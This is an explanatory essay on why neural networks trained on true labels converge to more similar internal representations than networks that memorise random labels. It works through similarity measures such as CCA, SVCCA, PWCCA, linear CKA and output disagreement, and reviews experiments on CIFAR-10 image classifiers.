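# Why networks that generalise converge to more similar solutions than networks that memorise, and the role of width

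## Generalising networks, memorising networks and what counts as the same solution

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function gives the desired answers on a set of examples. Training the same network twice from different random starts produces two different sets of weights. The two networks may still have arrived at the same solution, but this is harder to determine, partly because "the same" can mean several things.

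In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained groups of image classifiers from different random starts and compared their internal representations. Networks trained on correct labels resembled each other more than networks trained on random labels did. Wide networks, with many units in each layer, also resembled each other more than narrow ones did.

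It isn't obvious why networks trained on true labels should converge to more similar solutions than networks trained on random ones. In the label experiment, every copy fitted its training set almost perfectly, and all the copies with random labels were given the same random labels. Each training image had one label in either condition, so the networks had equally many labels to fit. It is also surprising that wider networks converge to more similar solutions, because they have more weights and so more ways to fit the same data. The topic is still open. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the phenomena that such a theory should cover.

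### The parts of a training run

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, the objective that scores its answers, and its learning rule. They count the random starting weights as part of the learning rule.

The architecture is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a unit is a small filter that slides across the picture, also called a channel or a neuron. Width is the number of units in each layer. The standard network of Morcos and colleagues had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first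 and 512 in the last. To vary the width, they multiplied every layer's number of filters by a common factor between 0.25 and 7, so the first layer had between 16 and 448 filters.

Their data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The training loss measures how far the network's answers on the training images are from the given labels, and the learning rule lowers it step by step. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training. A low training loss does not guarantee a high test accuracy. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that any number of classifiers fit a given set of data perfectly and behave differently on everything else.

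The seed refers to the random choices of one run. In the 2018 experiments with true and random labels, the copies within a group differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data, according to Google Research's blog post about the study, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018).

That leaves the representation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as the matrix of its activations. For a trained network given N images, a layer with D units has a matrix with N rows and D columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one image, and each column holds one unit's activations over all the images.

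### The random-label test

The memorising networks of 2018 go back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers with every training label replaced by a random one and the set-up otherwise unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test images. Even a plain network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels.

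A network that passes this test must have memorised the training labels. They were assigned at random, so the label on one picture of a frog carries no information about the label on the next. The only way to get all the training images right is to store, in some form, which image goes with which label. Because the labels are random, no training method could improve on the network's poor test score.

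A network's ability to store so much is less surprising than it sounds, because memorising takes relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer ReLU network that can produce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each, using only 2n + d weights. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 123,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network. It is more surprising that ordinary training found such a solution so easily. The learning rate schedule needed no change, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

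In this literature, a generalising network is one trained on true labels that also predicts well on inputs it has not seen, and a memorising network is one trained to fit random labels. Networks can also fall between these two extremes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. A network trained on partly random labels learns whatever regularity the labels still have and memorises the rest.

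"Memorising" also refers only to the labels. The images are real, so a network can learn something about them even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments in which networks were trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

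### Same weights, same representation, same outputs

Two runs could agree in their weights, in their representations, or in their outputs on inputs neither has seen. (Outputs on the training set are no use for the comparison when every copy fits it.)

Weights are the obvious thing to compare and the worst. Take a network with one input x, one layer of two ReLU units, and one output:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) + 3 · max(0, 1 − x)

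Unit A multiplies the input by 1, adds 0, and passes its result on with weight 2. Unit B multiplies the input by −1, adds 1, and passes its result on with weight 3. Both units replace negative results with 0 before passing them on. Listed by unit, the weights are (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3). If A and B trade places, along with their outgoing weights, the list becomes (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). Every entry changes, but the function stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Both versions give 6 at x = 3 and 9 at x = −2.

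As points in space, the two lists each lie at distance 4 from the origin and about 3.5 from each other. Judged by that distance, the networks would be very different. Averaging the lists works even worse, because it gives a network whose two units both ignore the input and whose output is 2.5 for every x.

A layer of M units has M! possible orderings, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes. For 64 units, that is about 10⁸⁹. The number of orderings for a whole network is the product of the numbers for its layers. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) points out that one can also permute the channels of convolutional networks. Training doesn't favour any particular ordering, so two runs have practically no chance of settling on the same one.

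Swapping the units is much less of a problem when comparing representations. For the inputs −2, 0 and 3, unit A outputs 0, 0 and 3, and unit B outputs 3, 1 and 0. The swap only exchanges two columns of the table, so a comparison that ignores column order finds a perfect match. Other changes are harder to classify. For example, multiplying A's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but turns A's column into 0, 0 and 30. Whether that counts as the same representation depends on which transformations the chosen measure ignores.

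How similar two networks' representations are can also be unrelated to whether the networks compute the same function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Different random starts led to six distinct networks in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, so their outputs must differ on some inputs other than the four that define the task. The researchers then enlarged the networks without changing what they compute, for instance by adding a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, which adds a column to the representation but contributes nothing to the output. Some of the resulting networks computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated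 tables of similarities between inputs, while others computed different functions but had highly correlated tables.

These larger networks are constructions, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. They still show that agreement in one sense does not imply agreement in the other. One partial exception is Klabunde and colleagues' observation that if the outputs of two networks differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

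Theiss and colleagues also show that representations of the same function can differ more as a network gains units beyond those it needs. Wide networks could therefore differ from each other more than narrow ones, which makes the 2018 finding about width more puzzling. If they differ less, something about how training selects among the possible representations must be responsible.

### What differs between two runs

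Two trained networks can differ because they had different seeds, different training examples or different errors in their labels. Experiments differ in which of these they vary. Morcos and colleagues gave every copy in a group the same images and labels, random or true, so different data cannot explain why their memorising networks differed. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analyse pairs of networks in which each network has its own independently drawn training inputs and independent noise in the answers.

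How much noise the labels contain and whether two networks share the same noise are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. Suppose that networks trained on noisy labels turn out less alike than networks trained on clean ones. If each network had its own noise, part of the reason may be that each fitted different errors. It would not follow that networks trained on one shared set of noisy labels must also be less alike. In the 2018 random-label experiment, the labels were completely random and every network was trained on the same ones.

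Research on test error shows how such a mix-up happens. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied how much the predictions of a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer vary from run to run, and why. This variance rises sharply near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model has just enough parameters to fit its training set exactly. The usual method of dividing up the variance accounts for one source of randomness first and attributes the remainder to the other, so the order determines whether the spike is attributed to the starting weights or to the sample of training examples.

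Adlam and Pennington's own decomposition does not depend on the order in which the sources of variation are taken, and it assigns the spike to the interaction between starting weights and sample. Averaging over either many starting weights or many samples removes the spike. Label noise makes it worse but does not cause it. Some analyses do fix an order, such as one in *What causes the test error?* (2020) that takes labels first, then samples, then initialisation, which leaves for initialisation only the variation it causes by itself. A claim that the seed accounts for little of the variation is therefore meaningful only if the decomposition is specified.

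### From convergent learning to the 2018 study

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gave the question of whether separate runs learn the same thing its modern form. It describes four copies of a network close to AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, trained on the large ImageNet dataset from different random starting weights. The four networks reached almost identical validation accuracies, from 58.65% to 58.84%. To test whether they also matched internally, Li and colleagues correlated units' activations over the same images, looking for a counterpart in one network for each unit in another. Many units had a near-perfect counterpart, but others had none.

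They recognised that matching unit by unit can understate how similar two networks are. One network might use six filters to detect faces and another five. The two would hold much the same information, but the sixth filter would be matched with an almost unrelated one. They went on to match small groups of units, and in 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which compares whole layers at once using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s.

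Meanwhile, Zhang and colleagues had shown that training on random labels produces networks that fit their data but cannot generalise. Morcos and colleagues combined this test with work on comparing networks' representations. They also changed the comparison method, SVCCA, because it weights every correlated direction in a layer equally, and their measurements suggested that many of those directions were noise the network did not need.

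## How the similarity of two networks is measured

Suppose two networks trained from different seeds receive the same N images. The activations of a layer in the first network form a matrix X, with one row per image and one column per unit, and those of the same layer in the second network form a matrix Y. The two layers can have different numbers of units. A similarity measure turns the two matrices into a single number.

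Comparing convolutional layers first requires deciding what counts as a column. A filter produces a value at every position in the image, so 64 filters applied at each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image produce 65,536 values. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's values over all positions, which leaves one column per filter but discards where in the image the filter responded.

An example with four images and two units per layer is small enough to work out by hand:

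| Image | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

In both layers, unit 1 separates images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4. Unit 2 is a third as strong, and it groups image 1 with image 3 in X but with image 4 in Y. A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's units, and it assigns one number to each image. The two layers share the strong direction given by unit 1 but differ in the weak one given by unit 2.

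### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a method for finding directions in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with directions in the other. The first pair of directions has the highest correlation that any pair can reach, ρ₁. The second pair has the highest correlation possible for directions that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left. A layer of 64 units and a layer of 128 units therefore have 64 canonical correlations. The calculation takes four steps:

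1. Centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean from it.
2. Whiten them by replacing X with P = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Y with Q = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). The matrix XᵀX holds the dot products between the columns of X. Multiplying by its inverse square root removes the correlations between units and gives every column length 1.
3. Compute PᵀQ, the dot products between the whitened columns of the two layers, and take its singular value decomposition, PᵀQ = UΛVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections), and Λ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal.
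4. Read the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … off the diagonal of Λ. They all lie between 0 and 1. The columns of PU, written h₁, h₂ and so on, are the matching directions in the first layer.

In the example, the columns already average zero and the two columns within each layer are already uncorrelated, so whitening only divides the first column by its length, 6, and the second by its length, 2. The columns of P are then (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), and those of Q are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The first columns of P and Q have a dot product of 1, and all other dot products between a column of P and a column of Q are 0. So ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0.

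The simplest summary is the plain mean of the c canonical correlations, or as a distance:

d = 1 − (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c) / c

In the example, the mean and the distance are both 0.5. The strong and weak directions count equally because whitening has removed the difference in their strength.

### Giving strong directions more weight

SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, deletes weak directions before comparing two layers. It finds each layer's principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most, and keeps just enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then takes the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations between the two sets of components it kept. In the example, the strong direction accounts for only 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and returns 0.5. If the first units had been ten times as strong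 as the second instead of three times, the strong direction would have accounted for 99.01% of the variance, and SVCCA would have dropped the weak one and returned 1.

Morcos and colleagues found their evidence of noise by comparing layers throughout training with the same layers at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They also compared an early snapshot of a layer with one from halfway through training, and picked out the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. The most correlated directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the least correlated quickly lost their correlation with the layer.

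Their replacement for SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but weights it by how much of the layer's activations it accounts for. If x₁, x₂, … are the columns of X, the raw weight of direction i is the sum of its absolute dot products with all of them:

a_i = |⟨h_i, x₁⟩| + |⟨h_i, x₂⟩| + …

Dividing each a_i by the sum of all of them gives weights α_i that add up to 1, and the distance is

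d = 1 − (α₁ρ₁ + … + α_cρ_c)

In the example, h₁ has a dot product of 6 with the first column of X and 0 with the second, so a₁ = 6. Similarly, a₂ = 2. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a similarity of 0.75 and a distance of 0.25. The weights come only from X, so swapping the two layers can change the result, though it doesn't here.

To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 inputs each. Between 20 and 199 of the units carried a signal, which the second layer contained in rotated form. The others carried weaker noise, drawn separately for each layer. Both layers always contained the full signal, so a good measure should have given about the same answer however many units carried noise. The plain mean fell steeply as the share of signal units shrank, because with 20 signal units, nine in ten of the correlations describe noise.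 PWCCA barely changed, and SVCCA fell less than the plain mean but more than PWCCA.

This test assumes that noise is weaker than signal. Morcos and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that removing small weights can compress a network, but a strong direction that the network never uses would still get a large weight in PWCCA's average. In their own results, the plain mean and SVCCA gave the same broad picture of generalising and memorising networks as PWCCA, but the plain mean did not show the generalising networks becoming more alike in the last two layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) independently tested similarity measures and also found PWCCA far better than the plain mean.

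### Comparing images instead of units

Another approach, which doesn't require matching directions, is to make a table for each network of how similarly it represents each pair of images, and then compare the two tables. Both tables have N rows and N columns whatever the widths of the layers, and their rows and columns are in the same order because the images are the same.

Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks, uses dot products between images as the entries. After centring, the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. To compare them, one multiplies each entry of K by the corresponding entry of L, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

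CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, K and L, each treated as one long list of numbers. In the example, the first row of K is (10, 8, −8, −10) and the first row of L is (10, 8, −10, −8). Their dot product is 324, and each row has a squared length of 328. The other three rows contribute the same amounts, so CKA is 324/328, or about 0.988.

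CKA is much higher here than the plain mean (0.5) or PWCCA (0.75) because it gives strong directions more weight. It can also be computed from units instead of images, as ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues use this form to show that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. If the strong direction is r times as strong as the weak one, the plain mean is always 1/2, PWCCA is r/(r + 1), and CKA is r⁴/(r⁴ + 1). With r = 3 these are 1/2, 3/4 and 81/82. The plain mean measures how many directions the layers share, while CKA mostly measures whether their largest directions agree, so a high CKA score is compatible with disagreement in many weak directions.

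Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the table. For each image, it takes the k most similar images according to each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all images, and ranges from 0 for no common neighbours to 1 for identical lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that large models trained on different kinds of data are converging on similar representations, uses this as its main measure. Its scores rose with better models but reached only 0.16, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

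The choice of k affects the score. In the example, each image's nearest neighbour is the same in both layers, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. At k = 2 it drops to 0.5, because the second neighbour of image 1 is image 3 in X and image 4 in Y. At k = 3 it is 1 again, but only because every image now has all the others as neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score also rises trivially towards 1 in large datasets as k approaches the number of images.

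For unrelated representations of N images, the expected neighbour overlap is k/(N − 1) at any width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance similarity of measures such as CKA grows with width unless they are calibrated. However, neighbour overlap ignores distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that two networks can place the same images near each other but at different distances.

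### What each measure ignores

Every measure treats some different matrices as equivalent, and three kinds of change matter most here. A rotation replaces the units with an equal number of perpendicular mixtures of them, which preserves all distances and angles between images. Rotations here include reflections and reorderings of the units. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number. An invertible linear map is any reversible linear mixing of the units, including mixings that stretch some directions and shrink others.

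The following table adds a second case to the worked example. In this case, the two units of Y have activations (3, −3, −3, 3) and (1, −1, 1, −1), so the layers share the weak direction and differ in the strong one.

| Measure | Same strong direction | Same weak direction | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | rotation, uniform scaling |
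| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 | uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | 0.012 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | rotation, uniform scaling, any change that keeps the neighbours |

PWCCA can change under rotation because its weights add up absolute values unit by unit. A direction of length 1 that lies in a single unit adds 1 to the sum. If it is spread evenly over two units, each adds about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum.

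Raghu and colleagues made a good argument, in support of their CCA-based approach, for ignoring every invertible linear map. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by its weights W. If one replaces X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix (for example, one that rescales a single unit), the product is still XW. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't change, so a measure of similarity arguably shouldn't either.

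Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a measure discards meaningful information. One of their reasons is that stretching affects training by gradient descent, the standard learning rule. Even a linear model learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and when a model has more weights than it needs, the solution it reaches depends on the scale of the inputs. Rotation has no such effect, provided the random starting weights favour no direction. Two layers that differ by a stretch may therefore compute the same thing now but would train differently from here on.

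They also found that the same components tend to be strong in different runs. When they coloured the CIFAR-10 test images by their position along the two largest principal components of one network, the same colour pattern appeared along the two largest components of a network trained from another seed. Distances between images, which depend mainly on these large components, are useful in practice, for instance in methods that transfer the style of one picture to another. The plain mean ignores the strength of components. In the table, it is 0.50 both for layers that agree only in their strong direction and for layers that agree only in their weak one.

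I find neither argument decisive on paper, and a practical test helps only somewhat.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy that scored as most similar, which should be the layer in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 1.4% with the plain mean of CCA.

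The gap did not hold for Transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Kornblith and colleagues took the activations at four points within each Transformer layer, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of them. Klabunde and colleagues also found that no measure stood out across the published tests. A direction's strength is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because the next layer can multiply a weak direction by a large weight. A difference between groups of networks is more convincing when it appears under several measures that are insensitive to different things.

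### Layers with as many units as images

Kornblith and colleagues state a theorem about measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Suppose two matrices X and Z each have N rows and D columns, where D is at least N, and that in each matrix no row is a weighted sum of the others. Any such measure must then give X and Z the same score against every third representation, however different the networks that produced them are.

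The proof constructs a linear map that turns X into Z. Adding D − N rows to X, perpendicular to the existing ones and independent of each other, gives an invertible square matrix X′. The same step extends Z to Z′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Z′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Z′, and the top N rows of that equation are XA = Z. So X and Z differ only by an invertible linear map, which does not affect the measure.

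Centring lowers the limit by one unit, because columns that sum to zero have only N − 1 independent directions. In the worked example, which has four images, the limit is therefore three units. If X gains a third unit that copies Y's second unit at a tenth of its strength, and Y gains a similarly faint copy of X's second unit, each layer contains all three directions that four centred images allow. All three canonical correlations are then 1, and their plain mean rises from 0.5 to 1. The theorem does not cover PWCCA, but PWCCA also rises to 1 because it is a weighted average of the same correlations. Linear CKA stays at 0.988.

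Real networks can reach this limit. For one CIFAR-10 image, 64 filters produce 65,536 values, and the dataset has only 60,000 images. Averaging over positions avoids the problem because it leaves one column per filter, and the widest layer in the 2018 experiments had 3,584 filters.

### Comparing outputs

Outputs are easier to compare than representations because each column has a fixed meaning. The third column is the probability of the third class in every network, so a measure should account for the order of the columns. Klabunde and colleagues therefore warn against using representational measures on outputs. CCA, for example, would give a perfect score to two networks that are identical except that their "cat" and "dog" outputs are swapped.

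The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two networks choose different classes:

disagreement = (number of inputs with different top classes) / N

Two networks can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two networks with the 85.75% test accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for training on true labels could disagree on at most 28.5% of the test images. Two memorising networks that guess independently and evenly among ten classes would disagree on about 90%.

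Generalising networks therefore agree more on test images partly because they are right more often, and a raw comparison of the rates says little about whether they make the same mistakes. One correction divides the disagreement by the error rate of one network. Another, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two networks chose independently, each with its own class frequencies. For the two guessing networks, both rates are 10%, so their kappa is 0.

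Disagreement counts only the top class and takes no account of confidence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full probabilities. If the networks assign probabilities p and q to the classes for one image, and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p_c ln(p_c/m_c) + ½ Σ q_c ln(q_c/m_c)

with the sums running over the classes c. One then averages over the images. It is 0 for identical probabilities and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when the networks put all their probability on different classes.

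The two measures can rank pairs of networks in opposite orders. With two classes, probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) count as a full disagreement but have a divergence of only 0.0002. Probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) count as agreement but have a divergence of 0.063, about 300 times as large.

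## What happens when networks memorise random labels

Morcos and colleagues trained ten networks, all with the same eleven convolutional layers. Five learned from the true CIFAR-10 labels. For the other five, they shuffled the labels among the images once and used the same shuffled labels for every network. Shuffling keeps the classes equally large, and by chance about one image in ten still gets its correct label. They trained the networks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Both groups finished with almost no training loss.

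The researchers then fed the training images to all ten networks and calculated the PWCCA distance between every pair at each layer. This gave ten distances per layer within each group of five, and 25 between generalising and memorising networks.

In the early layers, pairs of generalising networks, pairs of memorising networks and mixed pairs were all equally close. In later layers, generalising networks were much more alike than memorising ones. The distances between generalising networks were still well above zero, so even networks that do the task well don't converge to a single representation. Memorising networks were no closer to each other than to generalising networks. According to Google Research's post, this was true in the later hidden layers, and the intuition is that there are many ways to memorise a training set but fewer ways to find a solution that generalises.

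Surprisingly, memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to generalising ones. Two memorising networks have every training label in common, whereas a memorising and a generalising network share only about a tenth of them. The last hidden layer must carry the information the output layer needs to produce those labels, so two memorising networks should have at least that much in common there. PWCCA may have missed this similarity because it takes an average over many directions. Ten classes take up only nine independent directions after centring, while the last convolutional layer has 512 units. Averaging each filter over all positions in the image may also have removed some of the label information. The result therefore shows only that whatever memorising networks share in their late layers is too small a part of the whole for PWCCA to detect.

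The ten distances in each group also come from only five networks. Each network appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual run affects 40% of the distances. The error bars show the spread across pairs and don't account for this. The five memorising networks all learned the same shuffled labels, and a second shuffle would have been an easy way to test whether the result depends on those particular labels.

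### Other measures on the same networks

Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance and found no difference between the groups. This isn't evidence against the main result, because both measures depend on the order of the units, which differs from seed to seed.

SVCCA and the unweighted mean of the CCA correlations are better checks, and both gave broadly the same results as PWCCA. Their distances were larger than PWCCA's in the early layers, which is expected if those layers contain many weak, noisy directions, because neither measure weights directions by their strength.

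These checks mostly test whether the result depends on how the correlations are weighted. All three measures average the same kind of canonical correlations, so they could share a fault. Comparing the networks' outputs avoids that problem because outputs don't need to be matched first.

### Agreement on seen and unseen images

The output layer applies a softmax, a function that turns ten scores into ten probabilities. On the training images, the CCA distance at the softmax was necessarily close to zero within both groups, because a network with almost no training loss puts nearly all its probability on the label it was given, and every network in a group had the same labels.

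Only the generalising networks had similar outputs on test images. CCA is unaffected by a consistent relabelling of the classes, so relabelling alone cannot explain the differences between the memorising networks' outputs.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that each memorising network uses a different strategy to memorise the training data, but the networks' outputs are not enough to show this. Networks could disagree on most test images while memorising in much the same way. Suppose they all gave each new image the label of the most similar training image, but measured similarity slightly differently. With random labels, the two training images most similar to a new image usually have unrelated labels, so a small difference in measured similarity could change the answer.

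### Testing networks on images made for one of them

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared networks by generating images that one network assigned strongly to a class and showing them to another. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random labels. Each set contained two VGG11 convolutional networks with different seeds, a slightly deeper VGG13, and a ResNet32, which has a different architecture. All eight fitted their training sets perfectly. VGG11 scored 83.73% on test images when trained with true labels and about 10% when trained with random labels.

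To produce the images, Gu and Tresp trained a generator, a network that turns a list of 100 random numbers into a picture resembling those in CIFAR-10. The procedure for each class was as follows:

1. Start from a random list of numbers, z, and generate a picture from it.
2. Change z in small steps to raise the first VGG11's output for the class, leaving the weights of both the generator and VGG11 alone. They took 1,000 steps.
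3. Show the final picture, x, to VGG11 and to a second network, and compare their probabilities.

They used 100 random starts per class. The generator keeps the pictures close to real ones. Without it, the search could produce patterns unlike any photograph, on which the second network's response would mean little. The dissimilarity of two networks f¹ and f² is

Dist(f¹, f²) = (1/C) Σ_j D_KL(f¹(x_j) ‖ f²(x_j))

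where C is the number of classes, x_j is a picture made for class j, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/q_c). It is zero when the second network's probabilities q equal the first network's p. It has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when the second network all but rules out the class that the first one chose.

With true labels, the dissimilarity was very low in all three comparisons, even between VGG11 and ResNet32. With random labels it was high, even between the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp summarise this as networks having one way to learn but many ways to memorise.

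The phrase "one way to learn" overstates how similar generalising networks are. The search looked for pictures that VGG11 classified most confidently as ships or birds, and any two good classifiers should agree on clear examples. Two networks that are each 83.73% accurate can disagree on as many as 32.5% of ordinary test images, but the method tends to avoid such images. The late layers in the 2018 experiment also differed considerably between generalising networks. The finding about memorising networks is more convincing, because a picture that one VGG11 classified confidently did not get the same response from another trained on the same labels.

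Gu and Tresp used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, only for the networks with true labels. This difference could have distorted the comparison, so they also trained memorising networks with weight decay, and others with data augmentation, which shifts, crops and flips the training images. Neither changed how similar the memorising networks were.

They also varied the share of random labels. As that share increased, the networks became gradually less alike, with no sharp break between learning and memorising.

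### Disagreement during training

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, used larger groups of networks and followed them through training. They trained twenty networks in each of three conditions, varying only the starting weights within each condition. The first used CIFAR-10 images with true labels, the second used the same images with one fixed set of random labels, and the third replaced the images with random pixels. The networks were fairly shallow, with three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, but they were four times the design's base width.

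After every epoch they recorded three quantities on both training and test images. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a network gives to the correct label. Entropy measures how uncertain its prediction is. For disagreement they used a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that works for any number of networks, M:

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Here p_m is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average prediction across networks, and H is the entropy. If each network's prediction is confident but the average is uncertain, the networks must be predicting different classes, and the divergence is large. Attri and Guth express all three quantities in decibels, on a scale where a prediction spread evenly over the ten classes has an entropy of 10.

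Networks trained on true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels at first disagreed more on the training images as they began to memorise them, then came to agree almost perfectly. Their disagreement on test images kept growing, and they became increasingly confident about these images although their accuracy remained near chance. The contrast was even greater with random pixels.

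Disagreement can rise simply because the networks become more confident. Networks that spread their probability evenly over the classes all make the same prediction, so they cannot disagree. Attri and Guth therefore plotted disagreement against average entropy. They added a reference curve for twenty equally confident networks that each pick a class independently and uniformly at random. At full confidence, such networks would average about 8.9 decibels rather than 10, because twenty picks rarely spread evenly over ten classes.

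On unseen random pixels, the trained networks closely followed the reference curve, which shows how much independent guessers with the same confidence would disagree. Networks trained on real images with random labels fell somewhat below the curve, and networks trained on true labels fell much further below it.

A likely reason for the gap between random pixels and random labels is that real images resemble each other. A test picture of a white horse on grass may be close to a particular training picture, and several networks may then give it the same memorised label. Random-pixel images each have 3,072 independent random values, so they are all about equally far apart, and no test image is close to a training image. But Attri and Guth also mention experiments in which the label predicted for a test image was spread evenly over the classes as the starting weights varied. If that is true of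 each image separately, the networks do not favour any label for any image, and the gap must have another cause. One possibility is that the reference curve assumes equal confidence, while the confidence of real networks varies. Attri and Guth describe the curve as a reference, not a statistical test.

Either way, little agreement remains among memorising networks. Attri and Guth's results rule out the possibility that these networks all copy the label of the nearest training image using the same measure of nearness, because they would then agree on unseen images.

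Their other experiments show that memorising networks have some regularities in common. With a fixed batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the training set grew, even though random labels have no pattern that more examples could reveal. The formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training images, fit the number of epochs well. b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, between 72,000 and 78,000. If a network stored each label independently, extra images shouldn't make any one label quicker to learn. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

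### Longer training as an alternative explanation

Networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. With all 50,000 training images, Attri and Guth's formula gives about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels and about 36 with random ones. They stopped each group once its networks fitted the training set and their predictions on it agreed, so the memorising networks trained for longer. The twenty runs took 91 minutes with random labels and 52 with true ones.

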